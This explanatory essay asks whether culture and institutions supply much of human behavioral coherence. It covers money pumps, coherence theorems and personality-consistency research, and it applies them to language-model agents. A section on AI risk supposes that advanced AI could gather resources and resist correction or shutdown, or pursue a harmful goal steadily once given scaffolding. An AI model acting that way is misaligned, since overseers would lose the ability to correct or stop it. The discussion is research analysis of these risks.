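# How culture and institutions make human behavior more coherent, and whether the same methods work on AI agents

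## What coherent behavior is, and the claim that people borrow it from their surroundings

In the study of decisions, coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit together and serve the same goals. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists long treated coherence as something every sane adult has. Other writers in economics, philosophy and the study of organizations argue that people get a good part of it from prices, ledgers, calendars, contracts, job descriptions and office routines. They call these outside structures scaffolds.

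The question has become practical because engineers now build agents out of language models, which are programs that produce text, and many of these agents behave inconsistently. They lose track of a goal halfway through a long task, or handle the same request differently on two occasions. Anyone responsible for such an agent has to make it behave consistently, then find out whether the consistency comes from the agent or its surroundings. A clerk who never miscounts because the till checks every sum may well miscount at a market stall without a till. People have relied on outside supports like this for several thousand years, and the argument was first made about them.

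### Three kinds of coherence

A person's choices can fail to fit together even among the options available at a single moment. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the cup with less sugar in each case. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. None of these preferences looks foolish on its own, but together they mean that whichever cup the drinker picks, there is another the drinker prefers.

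People behave coherently over time when they do what they planned to do. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson give the example of dirty dishes, which people let pile up even though they know a plate is easier to wash before the food hardens. They consider this a failure because the person can expect to regret it. Someone who drops a plan without regret has changed their mind, but regret suggests that they wanted the original plan all along.

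Behavior can also be coherent across situations. A bookkeeper who checks every receipt at the office but leaves her own bank statements unopened at home seems to be careful about money only at work. Behaving differently in different places is not always incoherent, though. A fan who shouts at a football match and whispers in a library may be trying to fit in both times.

A person can have one kind of coherence and lack another. For example, someone who ranks every purchase perfectly may still put off going to the dentist for years. A person can also pursue a bad goal coherently, as a well-organized burglar does.

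### Transitivity and the money pump

*Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or more worth choosing. The coffee drinker's preferences violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Transitivity is a coherence norm, which means it concerns only whether choices fit one another, not whether A is worth having.

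The usual way to show the harm in breaking the rule is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leave it with less than it had at the start. Suppose Ana prefers a lamp to a clock, the clock to a radio, and the radio to the lamp, and will pay a dollar each time to swap an item for one she prefers. She starts with the lamp and $10.

| Trade | Ana gives | Ana gets | Money left |
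|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp and $1 | Radio | $9 |
| 2 | Radio and $1 | Clock | $8 |
| 3 | Clock and $1 | Lamp | $7 |

Ana has her lamp back and is $3 poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start again. After nine trades she has the lamp and one dollar, and in the tenth she gives up both for the radio. A smaller fee would only slow her losses. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to swap.

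Ana does badly partly because she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knew all three offers in advance and reasoned backward from the end, she would see that at the third trade she would pay to get the lamp. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with the lamp and less money, and she would rather keep the radio. So she would stop after the first trade, having paid a dollar for something she likes better, and the pump would fail.

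Gustafsson repairs it by changing the order of the offers. The trader first asks Ana for a dollar to end the dealings and let her keep the lamp. If she refuses, the trader offers the clock for the lamp at no charge, and if she refuses that too, the radio. Ana knows she would take the radio at the last step, so when the trader offers the clock, she would be choosing between the clock and the radio, and she would take the clock. Her first choice is therefore between paying a dollar to keep the lamp and ending up with the clock. She prefers to keep the lamp, so she pays, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

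Philosophers dispute whether losses like this prove that rationality demands transitivity; Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, holds that rationality demands it only in some cases. Ana could also act much more sensibly while still preferring the lamp to the clock, the clock to the radio and the radio to the lamp. If she kept a notebook of past trades, she would see at the third offer that she was about to buy back what she had owned an hour earlier. If she limited herself to one swap a week, she would lose no more than a dollar a week.

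### The claim in Simon and Clark

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, applied this idea to people in general. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how people in organizations decide, he listed what full rationality would require: complete knowledge of the consequences of every choice, an accurate sense of how one will value those consequences when they occur, and awareness of all the alternatives. People have only part of each. But Simon thought these limits can change, depending on the organization in which a person decides. He concluded that the rational individual must be "organized and institutionalized". An organization gives its members facts and aims that they would otherwise have to work out alone.

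Simon later went further. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (2013), he called human beings quite simple as behaving systems and attributed the apparent complexity of their behavior largely to the complexity of their environment. Complexity differs from coherence, but this is also a reason to look outside the head when explaining behavior.

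The philosopher Andy Clark (1997) argues in *Economic Reason* that standard economic theory works where outside structures leave little room for choice. The theory unrealistically assumes that people always maximize, yet it predicts the behavior of political parties and of firms in competitive markets tolerably well, while it fails for much else. A firm that ignores its costs goes out of business, so the surviving firms are those whose policies come close to maximizing profit, whatever their managers believe. Shoppers face weaker pressure, so their own ideas and quirks count for more, and the theory predicts their behavior less well. In the abstract that appears under the title *External Structure*, Clark describes language and institutions as filters on what a reasoner can do when time is short. Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019), in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially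 Extended Market Institutions*, quote Clark comparing the members of a firm under such pressure to "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine".

Part of this claim comes from a 1994 article by Debra Satz and John Ferejohn. As Protevi (2016) summarizes it in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, an observer can often predict what agents will do from the positions they occupy, without considering their psychology. For example, the behavior of parties is easier to predict than that of individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk, and other peasants in their place would do the same. Satz and Ferejohn also warn that when people under heavy pressure act as if they were maximizing, their behavior reveals little about human psychology.

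Competition can produce order by eliminating firms that go bankrupt, so that the survivors look rational even though no manager has become more consistent. A notebook, by contrast, changes what an individual can do. Heath and Anderson give the example of multiplying 43 by 87. Nearly everyone knows the procedure, but hardly anyone can remember all the partial products long enough to add them without pencil and paper. Someone trying to make a single agent more consistent needs an aid like pencil and paper, because elimination improves a population without improving any of its members.

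Clark's contrast between firms and shoppers is also open to doubt. Gallagher and colleagues object that households have budgets, which in principle scaffold them as much as the market scaffolds a firm, and that firms often fail to maximize profits. They add that markets create options as well as restricting them. For example, a company may change a price just to see how its rivals respond. If they are right, the amount of outside pressure cannot by itself explain why the theory handles firms better. Firms and shoppers also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of that pressure.

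### How much of the work scaffolds do

People who cite this tradition often mean different things by it. The weak version of the claim is that scaffolds help, which hardly anyone would deny. The strong version is that scaffolds account for most of the coherence in people's behavior. Heath and Anderson make the strong claim: "Remove the scaffolding, and we do not do very well." They reason that laboratory experiments have repeatedly found bad judgment and weak self-control, yet most people manage their lives, so something outside the laboratory must be helping them. Only 15 to 20 percent of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators or find that delay gets in the way of their major goals, which is fewer than the laboratory findings on impatience would suggest.

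The extreme version of this claim is that people have little coherence without scaffolds. Wilcox (2008), in *Against Simplicity and Cognitive Individualism*, comes close to it by treating individuals as one type of cog in larger thinking machines made up of groups and their devices. Wilcox offers this as a hunch, mainly about economic growth, and does not say that a person alone is incoherent.

We can separate the versions numerically. Someone who chose between lamp, clock and radio by tossing a coin for each pair would produce one of eight possible patterns. Two of the eight are cycles like Ana's, so chance alone gives cycles 25 percent of the time. Suppose that people with some scaffold, say a price list, produce cycles only 2 percent of the time, which is 23 points better than chance. The strong version holds if they lose more than half of those points when the price list is taken away.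 The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Version | Claim | Cycles without the scaffold | Share of coherence due to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Scaffolds help | 10% | 8 of 23 points, or 35% |
| Strong | Scaffolds do most of the work | 20% | 18 of 23 points, or 78% |
| Extreme | There is little coherence without them | 24% | 22 of 23 points, or 96% |

Real experiments of this kind are harder to interpret. Removing a support usually also puts people in an unfamiliar setting, and they may do badly for that reason instead. Wilcox similarly complains that economics experiments cut subjects off from the advisers and devices they would ordinarily use. Removing a support can also make it look less important than it was. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who trained on the abacus and can now do long calculations without one, their fingers still moving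 slightly. Taking the abacus away would barely affect their calculations, even though they learned the skill on it. To test the extreme version of the claim, researchers need agents that never had the support, such as young children, other animals, or people who grew up without money or writing.

Another useful test is to keep the structure and change the people. If each new clerk in a post behaves as the last one did, the post is probably shaping their behavior. If each clerk behaves differently, the person matters more.

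One argument against the extreme version, which doesn't depend on experiments, is that somebody has to set the alarm clock. Heath and Anderson themselves think of self-control largely as the ability to organize one's life so that one seldom needs willpower, and that takes foresight and a fairly settled idea of what one wants. A defender of the extreme version could borrow a reply from Wilcox, who holds that groups developed most of these devices over generations, so no single user had to be clever or constant enough to invent them. That seems right about how calendars were invented, but it is less convincing as an explanation of how a person keeps filling one in.

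### Language models, agents and the bearing on AI risk

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its weights are the numbers inside it that are set by training and stay fixed while it runs. Any other information it uses for a task must be in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A language-model agent is a model run in a loop that lets it use tools, see the results and act again. For example, the model writes a request to open a file, an ordinary program opens the file and adds its contents to the text, and the model continues from there. Engineers also use the word "scaffold" for the equipment outside the weights, such as note files, task lists, tools and rules.

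The removal test is much easier with AI agents than with people, because an engineer can run the same weights a thousand times with a task list and a thousand times without one. The abacus problem remains, because models train on text by people who had ledgers, plans and rules, and some of that order may already be in the weights.

The claim also bears on how dangerous advanced AI might be. One argument for danger assumes that more intelligent systems have steadier goals. A highly capable system would pursue the same aim for years and in all circumstances. Even if that aim were slightly wrong, the system would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, since both help with almost any aim. Writers on both sides cite humans as evidence. Humans are the most intelligent animals and complete projects that take decades, which suggests that intelligence and steady purpose go together.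 But clever people are not obviously more single-minded than anyone else, and the "hot mess" studies of language models examine whether more capable systems act less coherently.

If the strong version is true, human history is weaker evidence than either side thinks. A building fund, a guild and a set of drawings could keep masons of ordinary persistence working on one cathedral for a century. That weakens the case that intelligence alone produces fixed goals. But this is little comfort if steadiness is easy to add from outside. A model that drifts on its own might pursue a harmful goal for weeks once somebody gives it a notes file and a task list.

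## Choosing which kind of consistency to ask for

Anyone who wants a more consistent agent must first choose what to test. They can check whether its choices fit one another or whether they succeed, and an agent can pass either test while failing the other.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called these standards coherence and correspondence. According to *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009), Hammond held that researchers will reach different verdicts on people's competence depending on which standard they use. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives an example. One person is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives the opposite a 1 percent chance, so the probabilities add up to 100 percent. Another is 99.9 percent sure that HIV does cause AIDS and also gives the opposite a 1 percent chance,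 for a total of 100.9 percent. The second person has broken a rule of probability but would get the right drugs to patients. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the first person's, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result.

### The case for coherence norms

Defenders of coherence norms argue mainly that incoherent agents can be exploited. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money to anyone who offers the right trades, as Ana did with her lamp. More generally, an incoherent agent may follow a dominated strategy, which means that some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

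Economists model a fully coherent agent as one that maximizes expected utility. The agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then picks the option with the highest total. A coin toss for 10 units of utility or nothing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4.

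Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any other kind of agent is liable to follow dominated strategies. They infer that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, and so will probably seek resources and resist shutdown. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that one can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

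- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the rule that Ana's preferences broke.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

The theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

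Thornley doubts the completeness condition most. Suppose Ben prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor his long-lost wedding album to the other. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer the egg and the dollar. If it doesn't, he has a gap in his preferences. A trader could try to use the gap by getting Ben to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, leaving him a dollar poorer. But Ben's preferences permit these trades without requiring them, and he can protect himself by never choosing anything he likes less than an option he has already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar, he would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

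This rule never makes Ben act against his preferences, provided that his strict preferences are transitive, he knows what trades are coming, and he can reason backward from the last one. But after swapping her lamp for the radio, Ana would have to refuse the clock because she likes it less than the lamp, even though she likes it more than the radio she now has.

Gustafsson would still criticize Ben. He assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice, so an egg and a dollar that Ben gave up earlier are no reason to refuse the egg now. He adds that people who stick to a plan against their present wishes are irrational, and that people who change their wishes to fit the plan concede that the old ones were faulty. These last two points count against Ana more than Ben, who has no contrary wish to overcome. Thornley is also asking a different question, which is whether advanced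 AI agents will in fact have complete preferences. An agent with a reliable record of past offers can avoid the loss even if philosophers would reject its reasons, but it becomes vulnerable again if it loses the record.

*Why Not Subagents?* offers another defense, which is that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses out on gains even when nobody exploits it. John and David must share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite and John's least favorite. As a pair they therefore have no preference between anchovy and the other two, and they may be stuck with mushroom when someone offers them anchovy. They could sign a contract in which John sometimes allows a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David sometimes allows one from anchovy to pepperoni. With the right probabilities, they would get anchovy as often as before. The chance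 of mushroom might fall from, say, 30 to 20 percent while the chance of pepperoni rose from 30 to 40, which both would welcome. If they kept making such deals until none was left, they would act like a single agent that maximizes expected utility.

On this argument, agents have a motive to fill their gaps, but only under some generous assumptions. John and David must look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. They must also expect the same offers, and somebody has to enforce the contract.

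### What incoherence costs people

Ecological rationality is the view that a way of deciding is good if it succeeds in the environment where the agent uses it. Its best-known advocate is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Simon had asked for something similar in 1955, a theory of rational behavior that suited the information and computing power organisms really have, in the environments where they live (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*).

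If incoherence is as harmful as its critics believe, somebody should have recorded the damage. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for it.

| Coherence norm | Literature searched | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are transitive | 107 articles | Nobody whom others exploited again and again |
| Choosing and pricing give the same ranking | 1,036 articles | Four tested for it; exploitation reduced the reversals or their cost |
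| Equivalent wordings lead to the same choice | 11 articles, a 1998 review and 237 later articles citing it | Indirect signs in a few negotiation studies |
| A third option doesn't reverse the ranking of two others | 200 publications | None |

They also emailed a list of about 1,000 researchers to ask for examples and received ten studies. Only one seemed worth a closer look, an experiment in which people placed bets that broke a rule of probability.

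This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Arkes and colleagues partly acknowledge, because hardly anyone had tried to measure the harm from incoherence. The four studies that did had mixed results. People soon dropped their inconsistent choices when a trader took advantage of them, which suggests that the harm stays small mainly when nobody is exploiting the incoherence.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) provide more direct evidence from a study of medical beliefs. They asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer, and checked whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with one another and whether they matched the scientific evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

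### A simple rule that breaks transitivity

Suppose an investor wants to predict which of two cafés will earn more next year. If one has over ten more seats than the other, she picks it. Otherwise, she picks the one with the better customer rating. Psychologists call this kind of rule lexicographic because it involves checking clues one at a time, in order of importance, and stopping when one settles the question.

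| Café | Seats | Rating | Profit next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4.6 | $62,000 |
| B | 46 | 4.3 | $58,000 |
| C | 52 | 4.0 | $55,000 |
| D | 70 | 3.9 | $80,000 |
| E | 90 | 3.5 | $95,000 |

A and B differ by only six seats, so she goes by rating and picks A. For the same reason, she picks B over C. But C has twelve more seats than A, so she picks C over A, which completes a cycle. She is still right about nine of the ten possible pairs. If she ranked the cafés by seats alone, her choices would be transitive, but she would get only seven pairs right. She would get three right if she ranked them by rating alone.

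A cycle always contains at least one mistake, so some transitive ranking must do better in hindsight. Here the investor could multiply each rating by 30, add the number of seats, and get all ten pairs right. But she would have to know in advance to use 30, and if she used 10 instead, she would get only seven pairs right. Arkes and colleagues argue that when people must estimate such weights from a small sample, a lexicographic rule is likely to predict better than a weighted sum. They also cite a study of 51 environments in which 90 to 97 percent of comparisons had a structure that makes the two methods agree. The cycles are a side effect of a low-effort method that usually works, and don't improve predictions themselves.

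In another of their examples, the best policy is intransitive. An animal burns one unit of energy in each period and dies if its reserves reach zero. In patch A it has a 50 percent chance of finding two units and is safe from predators. Patches B and C carry a tiny risk of death but offer chances of 55 and 75 percent. On average, the animal breaks even in A, gains 0.1 units in B and 0.5 in C. When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, it does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if the animal will face the same pair of patches again. When the pair is A and C, it can stay safe in A for now and switch to C if its reserves run low. When the pair is A and B, it has to start using B early because B rebuilds its reserves so slowly.

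A defender of transitivity can reply that A with C as a fallback is a different option from A with B as a fallback, and that the cycle disappears once we describe the options fully. Gustafsson allows such finer descriptions only where it is rational to care about the difference, and he warns that without this limit any behavior would count as coherent. The reply seems right, but a defender who makes it concedes much to the ecological side, because nobody can apply the transitivity norm without first knowing what the agent needs and what situation it is in.

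### Consistency and wealth

The best evidence that coherence benefits people comes from the Netherlands, where Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, compared people's consistency in an experiment with their household wealth. They recruited 1,182 adults from a survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each adult decided 25 times how to divide a budget between two accounts, where points cost more in one account than in the other. The computer then randomly picked one decision and one of its two accounts to pay out.

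Choi and colleagues looked for contradictions between decisions. If someone buys one basket of goods when a second is cheaper, and later buys the second when the first is cheaper, no consistent ranking that treats more as better can explain both purchases. To measure how severe the contradictions were, they calculated how much they would have to shrink each person's budgets to remove them. A score of 1 means no shrinking is necessary. The average was 0.881, a cut of about 12 percent.

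The main analysis covered 517 households and used the score of the person who managed the money. A score one standard deviation higher went with 18 percent more wealth, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan barely changed the link. This is a correlation, and managing a larger fortune may give people practice that raises their scores.

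Someone can also get a perfect score of 1 by putting every point in the same account each time, even though this often means buying the more expensive points. A person's score may not carry over to other settings either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar task to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Customers' consistency in the task was unrelated to the consistency of their purchases.

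The psychologist Keith Stanovich has defended coherence norms on other grounds. On many of the disputed problems, people with higher cognitive ability give the coherent answer more often, which would be odd if that answer were a mistake. He also argues that mental shortcuts that served our ancestors can fail in a modern economy, where sellers design the surroundings to exploit them. This second argument fits the evidence on exploitation well, and an ecological theorist could accept it.

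### Which standard suits which agent

A reasonable rule is to judge an agent by its success when results appear soon enough to check, and to add a coherence norm when someone could profit from its inconsistency or when similar cases should be treated alike.

A trader needs coherent prices, because anyone who finds two prices for the same thing can buy at the lower and sell at the higher. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that competition makes the owners of valuable resources hard to exploit in this way, but gives them no equally strong reason to fill every gap in their preferences. The other speaker replies that gaps mean missed gains. An employer who checked only for coherence could still keep a trader who is consistently wrong about the price of oil.

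A patient needs accurate beliefs before consistent ones. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* describes a patient who reacts differently when told that an operation has a 90 percent success rate than when told that it has a 10 percent failure rate. Teaching the patient to treat the two descriptions alike does little good if the true success rate is 60 percent.

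A firm handles many similar cases, so it has to care about fairness as well as profit. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 45 percent of legal professionals found a defendant guilty when they read the DNA evidence as conditional probabilities, compared with 32 percent when they read it as counts of people. Similarly, an insurer could treat identical claims differently if its staff receive evidence in different formats. But a firm that insists on consistency in one goal may sacrifice another. An American doctor explained the prostate cancer test to a patient, who declined it and later died of the disease. After a court held the doctor's residency program liable for $1 million, he began recommending the test to every male patient, against his own reading of the evidence.

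A software agent that handles refunds should first give the right customers the right amounts. It should also be consistent, because if wording affects the refund, customers will soon learn which wording gets them more. But an engineer who rewarded consistency alone might end up with an agent that refuses every request. Engineers can also mistake an unusual goal for inconsistency. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) found that a standard estimate of "noise" could be high even for people whose choices contained no contradictions, because the formula assumed the wrong kind of preferences.

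The refund agent doesn't need complete preferences, and leaving them incomplete may be safer. *Why Not Subagents?* describes Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down. But if the paper's argument about contracts is right, such an agent would have a motive to complete its preferences itself.

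## Finding out how much consistency belongs to the person and how much to the situation

A judge who finds that an agent behaves consistently still has to work out whether the consistency comes from the agent or its surroundings. Psychologists have been trying to separate the two in people since the 1920s. Much of the resulting argument, known as the person–situation debate, was about how to measure consistency.

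### Low correlations between situations

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published a study of honesty in American schoolchildren. According to *An Aristotelian Critique of Situationism*, they gave over 8,000 pupils chances to be dishonest, such as by peeping or asking friends during a test, faking a sports result or keeping some coins. Pupils who were dishonest on one sort of test had only a weak tendency to be dishonest on another, although the tendency would be strong if honesty were a general trait. The average correlation between tests of different sorts was about 0.23, where 1 would mean that a pupil's score on one test perfectly predicted the score on the other, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it.

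Theodore Newcomb got an even lower figure a year later. As the psychologist Walter Mischel recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), Newcomb kept daily records of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

Mischel reviewed decades of such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and argued that people's behavior varies too much between situations for broad traits to describe it accurately. Critics of traits came to argue that the correlation between personality and behavior, or between behavior in two situations, seldom exceeds 0.30, or at most 0.40. Many concluded that situations matter more than personality.

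Behavior that a trait score fails to predict may be due to the situation, but it may also be due to chance, or to people reacting differently to the same situation. David Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed some famous effects of situations as correlations, the same scale used for traits. Being in a hurry had a correlation of −0.39 with helping a stranger, and the number of bystanders had one of −0.38. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority told people to give another person electric shocks, the victim's isolation had a correlation of 0.42 with obedience. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in social psychology lower, at 0.21.

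Funder also disputes that a correlation of 0.40 is small. If half of all trainees succeed, an employer who picks them with a test that correlates 0.40 with success will be right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. He also points out that people can change a lot between situations while keeping the same rank relative to one another. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the person who talks most at the party would probably also talk most in the queue.

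By the 1980s many psychologists had abandoned the strong claims about the power of situations, and very few would defend them today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*. But the low correlations have held up, and psychologists disagreed about what to do with them.

### Averaging over many occasions

Seymour Epstein argued that a single act is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait. A psychologist shouldn't judge punctuality by one morning, just as a teacher wouldn't grade a pupil on one exam question. Epstein's remedy was aggregation, or averaging a person's behavior over many occasions.

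The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If r is the correlation between two single occasions, the correlation between an average over k occasions and another average over k different occasions is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If behavior on single occasions correlates at r = 0.3, averages over 10 occasions should correlate at 3 / 3.7 = 0.81, and averages over 30 at 9 / 9.7 = 0.93.

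We can see why by looking at variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Suppose each score is the sum of a lasting personal level and a disturbance specific to that occasion. A correlation of 0.3 between two occasions then means that personal levels account for 30 percent of the variance and disturbances for 70 percent. In an average over ten occasions, the disturbances largely cancel out, and their variance falls to a tenth, from 70 to 7. The personal part stays at 30, so it now accounts for 30 out of 37, or 81 percent of the variance.

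Averaging does much less to predict what somebody will do next time, because the next occasion will have a disturbance of its own. The same assumptions give these figures:

| Occasions averaged | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The last column can't rise above 0.55, however many occasions we average. Both sides in the debate could therefore be right. An employer can rely on an average to predict how many mistakes a clerk will make in a year, but can't rely on it nearly as much to predict whether the clerk will make a mistake on tomorrow's big payment.

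Real data follow the pattern. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions, or about 84 each. Single responses were seldom consistent, but averages were highly consistent. In a 1983 review, Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley reported a similar result from Hartshorne and May's data on helpfulness. Any one test had a correlation of only about 0.20 with another, but five tests together had a correlation of 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

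Averaging has a serious drawback for studying scaffolds because it can hide their effect. Suppose a cashier makes no mistakes at a till that checks the sums and many at a market stall, and works four days a week at the till and one at the stall. Her weekly average will be very stable, but it will no longer predict her mistakes well once she moves to the stall full time. The formula assumes that new occasions come from the same mix as the old ones. Epstein himself warned that the wrong kind of averaging loses information and can make a measure less reliable.

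### Varying from hour to hour around a steady average

William Fleeson proposed describing a person by the whole spread of their behavior. He asked people to report several times a day how they had been acting, then plotted how often each person had been very talkative, fairly talkative and so on. He called the result a density distribution. Its center is the person's average, and its width is how much the person varies.

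Suppose Maya and Tom rate their talkativeness from 1 to 7 at the same six times in each of two weeks:

| | Week 1 | Average | Week 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2, 6, 3, 7, 2, 5 | 4.2 | 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, 4 | 4.3 |
| Tom | 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, 1 | 2.7 | 1, 4, 2, 5, 1, 2 | 2.5 |

In these made-up figures, Maya's scores span the whole scale, and Tom is more talkative than she is at four of the twelve times. But their weekly averages hardly change, and Maya's is always higher.

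Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher found this pattern across several studies. *How Stable, Really?* reports that individuals varied more over time than they differed from one another, especially in how outgoing and conscientious they were. *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics* describes variation within a person and differences between people as almost equal, and adds that the level each person varies around stays stable from week to week.

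The split between person and situation depends on what researchers ask about. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found in its diary data that differences between people accounted for 54 to 67 percent of the variance in trait-related experiences but only 31 to 55 percent of the variance in behaviors. The weekly averages of the experiences still correlated with each other at about 0.93 to 0.96. Older people may lead more regular lives than students, and a regular life would make anyone's average steadier. A stable average could therefore come from a stable personality or a stable timetable, and someone watching people in their usual surroundings can't tell which.

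### If–then profiles

Mischel thought that averaging threw away the most interesting part of the data. He gave the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If each keeps to his pattern, neither is behaving at random.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe such patterns as if–then profiles, in which a person does X in situation A and Y in situation B. They tested the idea at a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded what the child did in five situations: when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

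Most children are more aggressive when someone teases them than when someone praises them, so the researchers first removed these common effects by scoring how far each child was above or below the average in each situation. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less so when another child approached him kindly. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when approached kindly by another child.

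The researchers then split the observations of each child into two sets and checked whether the profile was the same in both. If the ups and downs were only noise, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. So the profiles are real, but much of the variation remains unexplained, especially for whining and friendly talk.

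In a study of 63 college students, Mischel and Philip Peake compared how consistent the students thought they were with how consistently conscientious they were across classrooms, dormitories and libraries. Students who called themselves consistent didn't behave more consistently from place to place than the others. But when Shoda later reanalyzed the data, the if–then profiles of the students who called themselves consistent had an average stability near 0.5, while the profiles of those who called themselves inconsistent had almost none. So an agent that reports being consistent may be right about its if–then pattern, yet its report may give a judge no reason to expect the same behavior in a new place.

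### What roles contribute

A job or a marriage puts a person in the same few situations day after day. Someone with a stable if–then profile would therefore act more uniformly after taking a job with a narrow range of duties, even if the person had not changed.

This explanation requires each person to behave more consistently across similar situations, and studies have found that people do. Michael Furr and David Funder found in 2004 that people's behavior was more consistent between situations that were more similar, whether the researchers measured similarity by participants' impressions or by objective features. Sherman, Nave and Funder tested this outside the laboratory in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency* (2010). On four occasions over four weeks, 202 students described a situation from the previous day and rated both the situation and their own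 behavior in it. The more similar a student's four situations were, the more consistent the student's behavior was. The link was strongest when students rated the situations, perhaps partly because they also rated their own behavior. Personality also predicted consistency after the researchers controlled for similarity.

Sherman and colleagues also found that one student's four situations resembled each other more than they resembled other students' situations. People partly choose their surroundings, so some of the consistency produced by a situation is also due to the person who chose it. People also interpret the same surroundings differently. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) put 189 people through standardized online group discussions and found that participants' behavior still varied with how they interpreted the situation.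 Among 1,596 people in daily life, some links between interpretation and behavior changed in strength or reversed depending on the company, the place and the activity.

Roles might also change people more permanently. Brent Roberts and colleagues proposed that people who commit to work, marriage and parenthood gradually become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable because others expect them to be responsible. In 2000 Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 longitudinal studies and found that traits become more stable with age. The correlation between trait scores about seven years apart rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and leveled off around 0.74 after 50. The theory could explain that timing, but so could aging itself, or people moving into roles that already suit them.

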